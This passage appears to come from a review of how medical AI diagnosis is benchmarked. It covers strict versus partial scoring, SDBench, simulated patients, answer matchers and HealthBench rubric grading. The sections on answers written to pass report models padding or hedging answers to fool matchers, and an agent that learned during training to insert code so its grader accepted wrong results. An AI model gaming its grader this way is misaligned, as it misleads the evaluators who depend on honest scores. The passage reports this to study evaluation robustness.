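The 80% figure depends on a strict scoring rule. The questions are select-all-that-apply, and Rao and colleagues gave them to the models exactly as the manual presents them, which implies that the models saw the options. One medical student per response matched the model's text to those options. A response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so naming four of five correct diseases was scored the same as naming none.

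The models scored much higher on the differential when partly correct lists earned credit. On the study's other measure, accuracy, they averaged between 81% and 90% over all the questions. A regression put accuracy on the differential about 21 points below accuracy on the final diagnosis. The final diagnosis had the highest accuracy of any stage, so its average must lie between roughly 81% and 100%, which puts the differential between roughly 60% and 79%. Accuracy that high is compatible with failure rates above 80% only if partly correct lists received credit.

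The stages rank in the same order under either measure. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023), an earlier study from the same group, measured the proportion of ChatGPT's responses that were correct on 36 cases from the manual. ChatGPT also did best on the final diagnosis, at 76.9%, and worst on the initial differential. The claim that models are weaker at the differential is therefore better supported than the claim that they fail at it four times in five.

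Neither measure shows that models settle on one disease too early. A list fails if it has one disease too many or one too few, so the failure rate can't distinguish a model that settles too early from one that includes too much. The stages also differ in how much a model has to get right. If a final diagnosis needs only one disease, the strict rule adds little difficulty there, while a long list gives a model many chances to make a mistake.

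Rao and colleagues also propose a combined score, PrIME-LLM, to reward balanced performance. They plot a model's accuracy in the five categories on a radar chart and divide the area of the shape by the area for a perfect model. The scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider range than plain accuracy, which the researchers take as a sign that the measure reveals hidden differences. But area grows with the square of accuracy, and squaring accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The models also ranked almost identically on both measures (a rank correlation of 0.98), so most of the extra spread comes from the squaring.

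### Tests in which the systems beat physicians

Nori and colleagues built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case opens with two or three sentences. The system can then question the patient, order a specific test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full file and releases a finding only when the system makes a precise request. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it on a five-point scale, where a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The researchers also added up the price of every test and charged $300 for each visit.

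For comparison, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through the 56 newest cases using the same gatekeeper. MAI-DxO, in the table below, is Microsoft's own system. It has one model, here o3, play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the costs.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
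|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a cost limit | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Unlike in ordinary practice, the physicians could not search the internet, open a textbook or consult a colleague, and all were generalists facing cases that would often go to specialists. *Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026, which included physicians who were allowed to look things up. The Chinese outlet 字母榜, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), gives their accuracy as about 36%, against about 83% for MAI-DxO. Reuters, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. In the 2025 version it was four times as accurate.

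Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in several experiments. In one, o1-preview wrote up its reasoning at four successive stages of 20 teaching cases. It earned a perfect score on a validated scale for 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. It also listed a larger share of dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses than physicians at the first stage, a more safety-critical measure, but the difference was not significant.

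Another experiment used the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The o1 model and two attending physicians each gave a differential diagnosis at three points in each patient's stay, using the text available at the time. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from a model. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

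| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right on nine more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. Two physicians are a small sample, but the result is valuable because nobody had edited the records for teaching. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, since emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgently to treat someone and where to send them next. The published version dropped "superhuman" from the preprint's title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024).

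### How the designs lead to opposite conclusions

Rao and colleagues found that models were weakest at the start of a case, which is also where Brodeur and colleagues found the models' largest advantage over physicians. These findings are compatible because o1 also had its lowest accuracy at triage, but the physicians' accuracy fell even more when information was scarce. Rao and colleagues did not include physicians and state that they did not design their study for such a comparison, so we can't tell from their failure rates whether physicians would have done better under the same rule.

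The two teams also scored lists in nearly opposite ways. Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung, and the model lists a lung clot, a heart attack and pneumonia. Brodeur and colleagues would give the list full marks because it contains the patient's disease. Under the rule that Rao and colleagues used, the list would fail if the answer key excluded pneumonia or included a fourth disease. The scoring rule can also change the result within one study. On 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. Its score was 97.9% when the graders also counted very close or merely helpful suggestions.

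Model settings also affect results. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning modes off to compare the base models, although several of those models normally perform better with reasoning. SDBench and the emergency study used models that reason before they answer.

Some of the advantage on SDBench may come from its choice of cases. Every patient in the original set has a disease, often a rare one, so a system that always suspects a rare disease is never penalized for false alarms. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives or performance on everyday complaints. The current version, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe on the page *SDBench*, adds cases from de-identified hospital records. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO beat the physicians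 across both sets of cases, though all the encounters were simulated.

Performance may also depend on where the information comes from. The gatekeeper in SDBench replies in clinical language and supplies test results on request. In psychiatry, a doctor depends much more on what the patient says and how the interview goes. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric encounters, compared 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and eight experts. On five objective measures, the trainees scored an average of 27 points above the strongest medical model, Baichuan-M2, and the experts scored 37 points above it. On subjective ratings, the best models scored higher than the experts for expressing empathy and for diagnostic rigour but lower for conducting the interview. A claim that AI "diagnoses better than doctors" may therefore hold for hard cases that laboratory tests can settle but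 not for cases that depend on an interview.

### When a person uses the model

A system that does well alone may do less well when a person uses it, because the person decides what to type and which advice to believe. An evaluator can measure this by randomly assigning people to use either the model or their usual resources, then giving the same cases to both groups and to the model alone.

Brodeur and colleagues report such comparisons from earlier work with GPT-4. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for physicians with conventional resources. Physicians with access to the model thus gained almost none of its advantage. On five cases about managing a patient's treatment, the corresponding scores were 42%, 41% and 34%, so physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

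With so few cases, these differences are uncertain. Even the newer o1-preview's 20-point lead over physicians without AI on the diagnostic cases fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). It is also unclear from the figures whether the physicians ignored good advice or failed to ask for it. Still, the figures show why claiming that a model can diagnose a case requires different evidence from claiming that doctors diagnose better with its help.

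Patients may find it harder than physicians to use a model well, because they may not know which symptoms matter. This point came up in a September 2026 dispute, covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). Writing in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued that AI alone will probably provide better care in cognitive medical work than doctors do, whether or not the doctors use AI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objected that some of their evidence came from simulations. He also cited an article published in *Nature* that February, according to which most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from a chatbot.

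Emanuel says the argument is a forecast for four years from now, so present difficulties don't refute it. But a test with a simulated patient would tend to miss the problem Whyte describes. CRAFT-MD's simulated patient answered almost every question accurately when the vignette contained the answer, but a real patient may forget a medicine, misunderstand a question or stop replying.

### Costs of simulating the patient

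Simulation reduces the time people must spend on conversational tests. Johri and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations in two to three days and needed about 16 hours of expert review. They estimated that people would have needed about 500 hours to play the patients and another 650 to evaluate the results.

But the simulated patient introduces its own errors. In the CRAFT-MD reviews, it gave relevant and complete answers 94.25% of the time. If incomplete answers occurred independently, a conversation with ten questions would have a 55% chance of containing none. The true chance is probably higher, because incomplete answers clustered where the model had asked several things at once.

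Questions that the case file doesn't cover are a harder problem. The CRAFT-MD patient either said that it had no information or denied the symptom, and a false denial could steer a model away from the right disease. In early trials of SDBench, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but Nori and colleagues noticed that the system could tell from this reply that it was on the wrong track. So they had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. That is reassuring about leaks, but a model that knows the final diagnosis is still guessing what a real test would have shown.

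Interactive tests also weaken the paired comparison that made the format gap easy to interpret. Two systems may start from the same case, ask different questions and base their diagnoses on different evidence. The same system can also proceed differently on a second run, which is why Johri and colleagues repeated each conversation five times. Repetition reduces the noise from this variation but doesn't increase the number of patients in the test.

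An evaluator can regain some of the lost control by having each model also diagnose from the other's transcript. If model A diagnoses correctly from the questions and answers that model B collected, but B does not, B's weakness is in interpreting the evidence. If both fail on B's transcript but succeed on A's, B probably asked the wrong questions.

Scores from different interactive tests are also hard to compare, because each score depends on the model that plays the patient or gatekeeper as well as on the cases and the grader. GPT-4's 26.4% on CRAFT-MD and GPT-4o's 49.3% on SDBench do not show how much the newer model improved, because GPT-4o could order tests on SDBench and a different model judged its answers by a different rule. A fair comparison would run both models against the same simulated patient. Even then, as Alaa and colleagues objected, a simulated conversation is a constructed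 test.

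## Scoring an open answer against a reference answer

When a model picks an option, a program can check the letter. When the model writes its own answer, a grader has to decide whether the text is correct. Chandak and colleagues state this as a problem of set membership. Let Q be the question, R the model's response and A_Q the set of all texts that answer Q correctly. The grader must decide whether

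R ∈ A_Q.

A program could score answers by comparing strings if A_Q held a single text. For most questions A_Q is far too large to list, because an answer can be phrased in many ways and some questions have several different right answers. Multiple choice avoids the problem by showing the model one member of A_Q among several wrong answers, but the model then only has to recognise a correct answer.

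Answer matching keeps the question open-ended and makes grading easier. A second model, the matcher, receives the question Q, the response R and one reference answer a, and determines whether R means the same as a in the context of Q. It doesn't have to determine whether a is true. A judge without a reference receives only Q and R and must determine whether R is correct, which can be about as hard as answering the question.

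### One diagnosis under three graders

Suppose a vignette describes a thin ten-year-old with constant thirst, weight loss and very high blood sugar. The reference diagnosis is "type 1 diabetes mellitus", and the model's answer is "juvenile-onset diabetes". Exact string comparison rejects this answer even though it is an older name for the same disease.

Counting shared words can score a wrong answer above a right one. The usual measure, token F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the response. If the reference is "type 1 diabetes mellitus", the correct answer "juvenile-onset diabetes" has shares of one in two and one in four, so it scores 0.33. "Type 2 diabetes mellitus" shares three of its four words with the reference and scores 0.75, although it names the wrong type and a child with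 type 1 needs insulin to survive. Any cut-off that accepts the right answer therefore also accepts the wrong one.

A competent matcher accepts "juvenile-onset diabetes" as a synonym for the reference answer, type 1 diabetes, and rejects type 2 if its instructions require the same type. A judge without the reference has to diagnose the child first. If it also arrives at type 2, it will accept the wrong answer.

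String comparison often fails. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared it with human verdicts on 141 answers to general knowledge questions. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any response that contained the reference answer reduced the wrongful rejections to 19 but passed two wrong answers. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, compared a keyword grader with physicians on 240 items. They agreed on 130, and the grader was too strict on 97 and too lenient on 13.

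### The right disease and the wrong subtype

If the model answers only "diabetes", the verdict depends on the matcher's instructions. Chandak and colleagues require a response to contain at least as much information as the reference, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. Under this rule, "type 1 diabetes with ketoacidosis" would pass and "diabetes" would fail.

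Under the grading prompt in *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), a clinical evaluation in Brazilian Portuguese, a diagnosis is correct if it is identical or clinically equivalent to the reference answer, and incorrect if it is wrong or unrelated. The prompt doesn't cover answers that name the right disease but give the wrong subtype or none, so how they are graded depends on the judge.

That standard can change a result completely. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, had models investigate 2,500 simulated cases, mostly of rare diseases, and write a diagnosis. The researchers graded each match on four levels:

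- Full: the same fully specified disease, in any wording.
- Core: the same underlying disease, with a qualifier such as the subtype, site or stage missing or wrong.
- Partial: only a component of the diagnosis, such as its cause or a complication.
- None: no valid correspondence, even if the two diseases affect the same organ.

GPT-5 scored 54.2% when core matches counted as correct and 22.0% when only full matches did. GPT-4o scored 37.9% and 20.8%. GPT-5's lead falls from 16 points to about 1 under the strict rule because most of its diagnoses accepted under the looser rule had a missing or wrong qualifier. Core matches may be enough to support a claim that a model can point a doctor towards the right disease, but full matches are needed wherever the subtype changes the treatment if the claim is that the model can choose the treatment.

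Judges disagree about subtypes even when the four levels are written out. Zhan and colleagues tested eight judges on pairs of diagnoses from a catalogue of rare diseases. Ten pairs were two subtypes of one disorder, which should count as a core match and score 0.85. On average, GPT-4o gave these pairs 0, Claude Sonnet 5 gave 0.645 and Gemma 4 26B gave 0.765. All eight judges correctly gave 0 to pairs of unrelated diseases. The researchers then had a program look up each pair in three disease catalogues and raise any score that was too low, which brought every judge to 0.85 on the subtype pairs. That result is partly circular because one of those catalogues had also supplied the pairs. On 139 harder pairs, whose labels at least one physician had endorsed, the lookup hardly changed the judges' accuracy.

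Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, measure how far apart two diagnoses lie in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, instead of giving a single verdict. They asked 22 models for five possible diagnoses in each of 730 synthetic cases. The models used 4,905 different wordings, which a search program and a language model reduced to 1,507 codes. A diagnosis earns credit for each level it shares with the reference, from the code itself up through its category, section and chapter. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes share only a section and a chapter, so one would earn half credit for the other. An underactive thyroid shares only the chapter with diabetes and would earn a quarter, though it would be a useless diagnosis for the thirsty ten-year-old.

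MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 20th place to 2nd under this measure. Lim and colleagues conclude that conventional scoring undervalues models that recognise the right area of medicine. But the conventional measure checked whether the patient's actual disease was among the five, while the new one compares all five with a reference list of possible diseases, so the rise can't be attributed to partial credit alone.

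### Scott's π and agreement with human graders

To test a grader, an evaluator compares its verdicts with trusted ones. The plain rate of agreement can mislead. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that accepts everything will agree with the trusted verdicts 70% of the time. Scott's π corrects for agreement that chance would produce:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)².

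P_o is the observed agreement, and p and q are the shares of answers that the two graders accept. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the grader that accepts everything, p is 0.7 and q is 1, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.745 and π is about −0.18. Chandak and colleagues prefer π to the better-known Cohen's κ because, for the same observed agreement, κ rises as the graders' acceptance rates move apart.

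They first measured agreement on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest competition problems in the MATH benchmark, where a rule-based program supplies trusted verdicts.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
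| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, taking the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |

When both graders accept about half the answers, a π of 0.97 means they agree on about 98.5% of them, and a π of 0.72 means they agree on about 86%. A tiny model given the reference answer therefore graded far better than a model almost 400 times its size without it.

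The multiple-choice figures have a different meaning because a multiple-choice test has the model attempt the problem again in another form, whereas a matcher and the rule-based program grade the same response. Some disagreement would remain even with perfect grading, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The 0.26 shows that success with options is a poor guide to success without them on the same problem. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the two methods often marked different problems as solved.

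A rule-based program can't check the answers in MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, so two of the researchers graded them by hand. They read 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions, 200 from each of four models, and the same four models' responses to all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. They used a five-point scale to rate how well each response matched the reference, looked things up online, and allowed an error of up to 1% in numerical answers. They then calculated π on the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that passed their filter.

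Recent models that graded answers by matching them to a reference agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged answers without a reference did clearly worse. For DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 80% of the errors in judging without a reference were wrong answers accepted as correct, so these judges would have overstated the tested models' accuracy.

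The human graders also worked from the reference, because the questions covered more fields than two people could master. The study therefore shows that matchers apply a reference much as people do, but it does not show that the reference is right. The filter also removed many of the cases where specificity is in doubt, and such cases are common in medicine.

Physicians also find it hard to judge which exam option a free-text diagnosis expresses. Fang and colleagues had two physicians make this judgment for 70 diagnoses. The physicians made the same choice as the model judge in 80.7% of their ratings, and they agreed with each other on 84.6% of the diagnoses. Physicians may therefore disagree among themselves about some of the matches that the judge accepted but these two did not confirm.

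### Rankings and cost

A flawed test can still rank models correctly, so Chandak and colleagues also compared rankings. Without answer options, some commercial chat models rose, Gemma 3 27B dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond. Only some of these changes were statistically significant. The choice of matcher mattered much less. No model's rank changed significantly whether the matcher was DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B.

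The choice of questions did matter. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also dropped considerably on the unfiltered MMLU-Pro, but not on the filtered questions. These two drops are evidence against Chandak and colleagues' suggestion that underspecified questions may do little harm to a ranking because they act as noise. Some models may be better than others at guessing what an examiner had in mind, which would move them up a ranking even if they knew no more.

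On the filtered GPQA-Diamond, the best model reached only 60% without answer options. Chandak and colleagues take the lower scores in this format as a sign that a benchmark that looks nearly solved in multiple-choice form can still separate strong models. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the 60% is little help in judging how much room the benchmark leaves for current systems.

Matching adds a second model to every test. Even so, across 17 models and both benchmarks, evaluation with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher cost no more than multiple choice, and evaluation with Llama 4 Scout cost less. Most of the money pays for text that the tested models write, since comparing a finished answer with a reference takes relatively little text. Every model wrote more when it saw the options. Typically, a model first solved the problem as if there were no options. If its result was not on the list,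 it tried again or went through the options one by one.

Part of the saving may come from models reasoning less when they see no options, as some did in the medical comparison by Nananukul and Kejriwal, and this could also make their responses less accurate. The cost comparison also leaves out human work. At the reported pace of about one minute per MMLU-Pro question and five per GPQA-Diamond question, the two graders spent about 60 hours in total. Other evaluators can reuse the filtered questions, but a hospital that builds its own test would have to do this work itself.

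### Incomplete and wrong references

A matcher can reject a correct answer because it is missing from the reference list, such as TALENs when the reference is CRISPR. Feng and colleagues measured this on 624 answers to general knowledge questions. A judge that saw only the reference list wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the list was incomplete. In a later sample from EVOUNA, a public collection of graded answers, they estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

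This is compatible with the medical studies in which judges were too lenient, because the two groups of researchers used different standards. Fang and colleagues asked whether an answer expressed a particular option, and their judge sometimes marked a match where physicians did not. Feng and colleagues asked whether the answer was true, regardless of the reference, so the same matcher can be too strict by their standard and too lenient by Fang's.

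Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader, FactForm, that accepts an answer if it matches the reference and otherwise consults evidence from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the answer cannot influence which evidence it finds. On new questions, correct answers lost an average of 0.08 of a mark, compared with 0.20 under a yes-or-no judge that saw only the references. But wrong answers gained an average of 0.07 of a mark, compared with 0.03 under that judge. This could make FactForm the worse choice for a medical test, where accepting a dangerous answer may matter more than rejecting a good one.

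A wrong reference is harder to notice than an incomplete one. In *ClinicalBench*, defective references accounted for 63% of the keyword grader's wrongful rejections and 85% of its wrongful acceptances. Even a grader that matched answers to the references perfectly would have made many of these errors.

Matchers don't always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had judges grade two answers to each question, one that matched the reference and one that did not, then repeated the test with a false reference and answers that did and did not match it. On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by rejecting everything. With a plausible false reference, it dropped from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost about two points with the random reference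 and one with the plausible one. The judges' own beliefs seem to explain the failures, since the failures disappeared when the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed.

A matcher that overrules false references may correct some scores, but its verdicts then depend on what it has learned, and the evaluator can no longer tell which standard produced the score. An evaluator can check for this by planting a few false references in a test and seeing whether the matcher follows them. Any question where the matcher's verdict conflicts with the reference deserves expert review regardless.

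### Answers written to pass

A model might raise its score by giving a vague answer or naming several possible answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) did in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, using questions from the same two benchmarks. They prompted two models to pad their answers, to give vague answers with several possibilities when unsure, or to put the correct answer first and contradict it later. Scores generally fell, except with one small matcher, Gemma 2 2B, which also gave inflated scores to ordinary answers and in some cases accepted all of them.

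Yes-or-no grading was less vulnerable to vague answers than grading on a scale from 0 to 1. On GPQA-Diamond, vague answers with several possibilities turned a rejection into an acceptance on at most 9% of questions, but raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions when the matcher could give partial credit. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a rise of as little as 0.1 on the scale counted as a success.

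These tricks came from fixed prompts. Training is a harder test for a matcher, because a model can try thousands of responses and learn from whichever ones earn a reward. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent trained against the benchmark's grader learned to insert complex code that led the grader to accept wrong results. The developers stopped this by adding a further check.

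Zhan and colleagues provide indirect evidence from medicine. They used a matcher to reward an 8-billion-parameter model during training, and gave a core match the same credit for correctness as a full one, so naming the subtype earned no extra credit. Accuracy with core matches allowed rose from 24.7% to 37.1%, and accuracy on full matches alone rose from 9.0% to 15.3%. Full matches made up 36% of the accepted diagnoses before training and 41% after it, so the model did not improve its score by becoming vaguer. But the final test used the same matching procedure as the training, so answers that exploited flaws in the matcher would probably have been accepted in both.

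Instructions can close some of these loopholes. But a model that lists five diseases could pass under the prompt that Chandak and colleagues used, which allows additional correct answers, or under the accuracy measure of Zhan and colleagues, which ignores extra diagnoses. The CRAFT-MD rule against naming several diseases prevents this and suits a test of whether a model can commit to one diagnosis.

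### When checking is easier than matching

For some tasks, a reference answer hardly helps. Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a network that contains a loop. A program can find a loop quickly, but deciding whether two networks have the same structure is a harder computation, and a correct network may look nothing like the reference. A medical example is planning a week's diet below a certain salt limit. A grader can add up the salt to check the diet, since comparing it with a reference diet wouldn't show whether it meets the limit.

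Other tasks have too many good results to list and no simple test of success. Chandak and colleagues exclude translation and summarization from answer matching for this reason, and propose having a model grade such work against a rubric.

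## Scoring with rubrics, experts and model judges

Two good physicians may choose different drugs for the same patient or put the next steps in a different order, so a grader who compares every treatment plan with one reference plan will reject good work. Advice to a patient poses the same problem. Evaluators instead ask the grader to give an overall mark, choose the better of two answers, or apply a rubric.

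| Method | What the grader sees | What the grader returns | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic rating | The question and one answer | One mark, such as 4 out of 5 | Graders weigh qualities differently, and good writing can hide an omission |
| Pairwise preference | The question and two answers | The better answer | The order of the answers can affect the choice, and both answers may be bad |
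| Rubric | The question, one answer and a list of criteria | "Met" or "not met" for each criterion | The list may leave out something important, and the weights are a matter of opinion |

Suppose a grader is given two treatment plans for a pneumonia patient who is allergic to penicillin. Plan A is well written but prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. Plan B is terse but prescribes a safe antibiotic. A grader who gives each plan an overall mark may overlook the allergy and rate A higher, and the mark won't show why. A grader who compares the two plans can make the same mistake, and even a correct preference for B would not show that B is good enough to use. A rubric with the criterion "avoids penicillins" makes the grader check the drug, but if the rubric omits this criterion, A may still score higher.

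### How HealthBench adds up a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the best-known medical benchmark of this kind. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria. Each conversation has its own list, with a median of 11 criteria. The scoring has four steps:

1. The model under test reads the conversation and replies to the last message.
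2. A grading model checks the reply against one criterion at a time and returns "met" or "not met". OpenAI used GPT-4.1 for this, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).
3. A program adds up the points for the criteria that the reply met. Criteria carry between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe things a reply should not do.
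4. The program divides this total by the highest total possible:

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points).

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. One reply can score below zero, but the average cannot.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* is a public version of the benchmark that runs on the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Its documentation illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. The table uses four criteria from that example and two invented replies.

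| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to monitor for safety | +7 | Met | Met |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Total, out of a possible 18 | | 10 | 7 |
| Score | | 56% | 39% |

Reply A scores higher even though it contains an invented fact. That ranking may be reasonable if the invention is a harmless statistic about needles, but not if it is an insulin dose, and the criterion deducts eight points either way.

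*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because strengths make up for faults, and instead requires a minimum level of coverage. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a stricter benchmark, PhysicianBench, which tests AI agents on 100 tasks in simulated health records. A run succeeds only if it passes both the automated checks of the record and the rubric. All-or-nothing rules prevent a good explanation from cancelling out a dangerous order, but, like the strict rule that Rao and colleagues used, they give a nearly complete answer the same score as a useless one.

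The HealthBench score also mixes several constructs. By Inspect Evals' count, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. A short reply can therefore get a low score even if every statement in it is true. A claim about medical knowledge should be based on the accuracy criteria, which the benchmark can report separately.

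### How well the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the physicians' 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each of which pairs one reply with one criterion.

GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. An F1 score combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 averages this score with the corresponding score for "not met". Because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", a grader that accepted everything would have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

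GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but this is a low standard. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, nearly all of which had exactly two graders. Two graders who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Scott's π is therefore roughly 0.36 (1 − 0.225/0.354), which is closer to chance agreement (0) than to perfect agreement (1).

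A model that matches physicians in this sense is also not equivalent to a panel of them. If one physician is too generous on a case and another is too strict on the next, their errors partly cancel out over thousands of cases, but a single model that is too generous about a certain kind of reply will repeat the error every time.

The comparison also covers only 34 general criteria, on which HealthBench's physicians had reached a consensus. Most of the 48,562 criteria that produce the main score are specific to one conversation. These may be easier to apply because they are more concrete, or harder because they require specialist knowledge, and the figure of 0.709 does not show which.

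A different grader can change the scores considerably. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, and publishes its results beside OpenAI's.

| Model tested | OpenAI's score | Score with GPT-4o mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |

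The order of the six models stayed the same, but the best models lost points and the weakest gained some. A grader that makes more mistakes in both directions would produce this pattern. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.02 to 0.21. The grader may not be the only cause, since most of these runs used 250 conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a later version. Still, readers comparing HealthBench scores from two sources should check that both used the same grader.

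### Scores on HealthBench and its successor

The best model in May 2025, o3, scored 0.60 on HealthBench and 0.32 on the Hard subset. OpenAI also had physicians write replies. Those written without AI scored 0.13. When physicians worked from replies by April 2025 models, their replies scored 0.48, about the same as the models' own (0.49).

The physicians' 0.13 is slightly below the 0.16 of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model that few people would trust over a doctor. The two figures may come from different conversations, but a likely reason for the physicians' low score is that busy physicians write short replies and the criteria reward complete ones. The result is good evidence that models write fuller replies to chat messages than physicians do, but poor evidence that models know more medicine.

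OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional in April 2026 with 525 cases in which a clinician consults a model, each with its own physician-written rubric. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the cases come from doctors who were trying to make the models fail, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. On a scale from 0 to 100, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Using GPT-5.4 inside the product raised its score by 10.9 points, more than the model's 4.4-point lead over the physicians.

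Later models have scored slightly higher. The software company Vellum lists scores from OpenAI's September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra: 63.4 for Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. But OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September to correct a misconfigured evaluation, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's 2.5-point lead over Fable 5 predates that correction, so it is weak evidence that Astra was better at this work.

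### Five scenarios and 184 criteria

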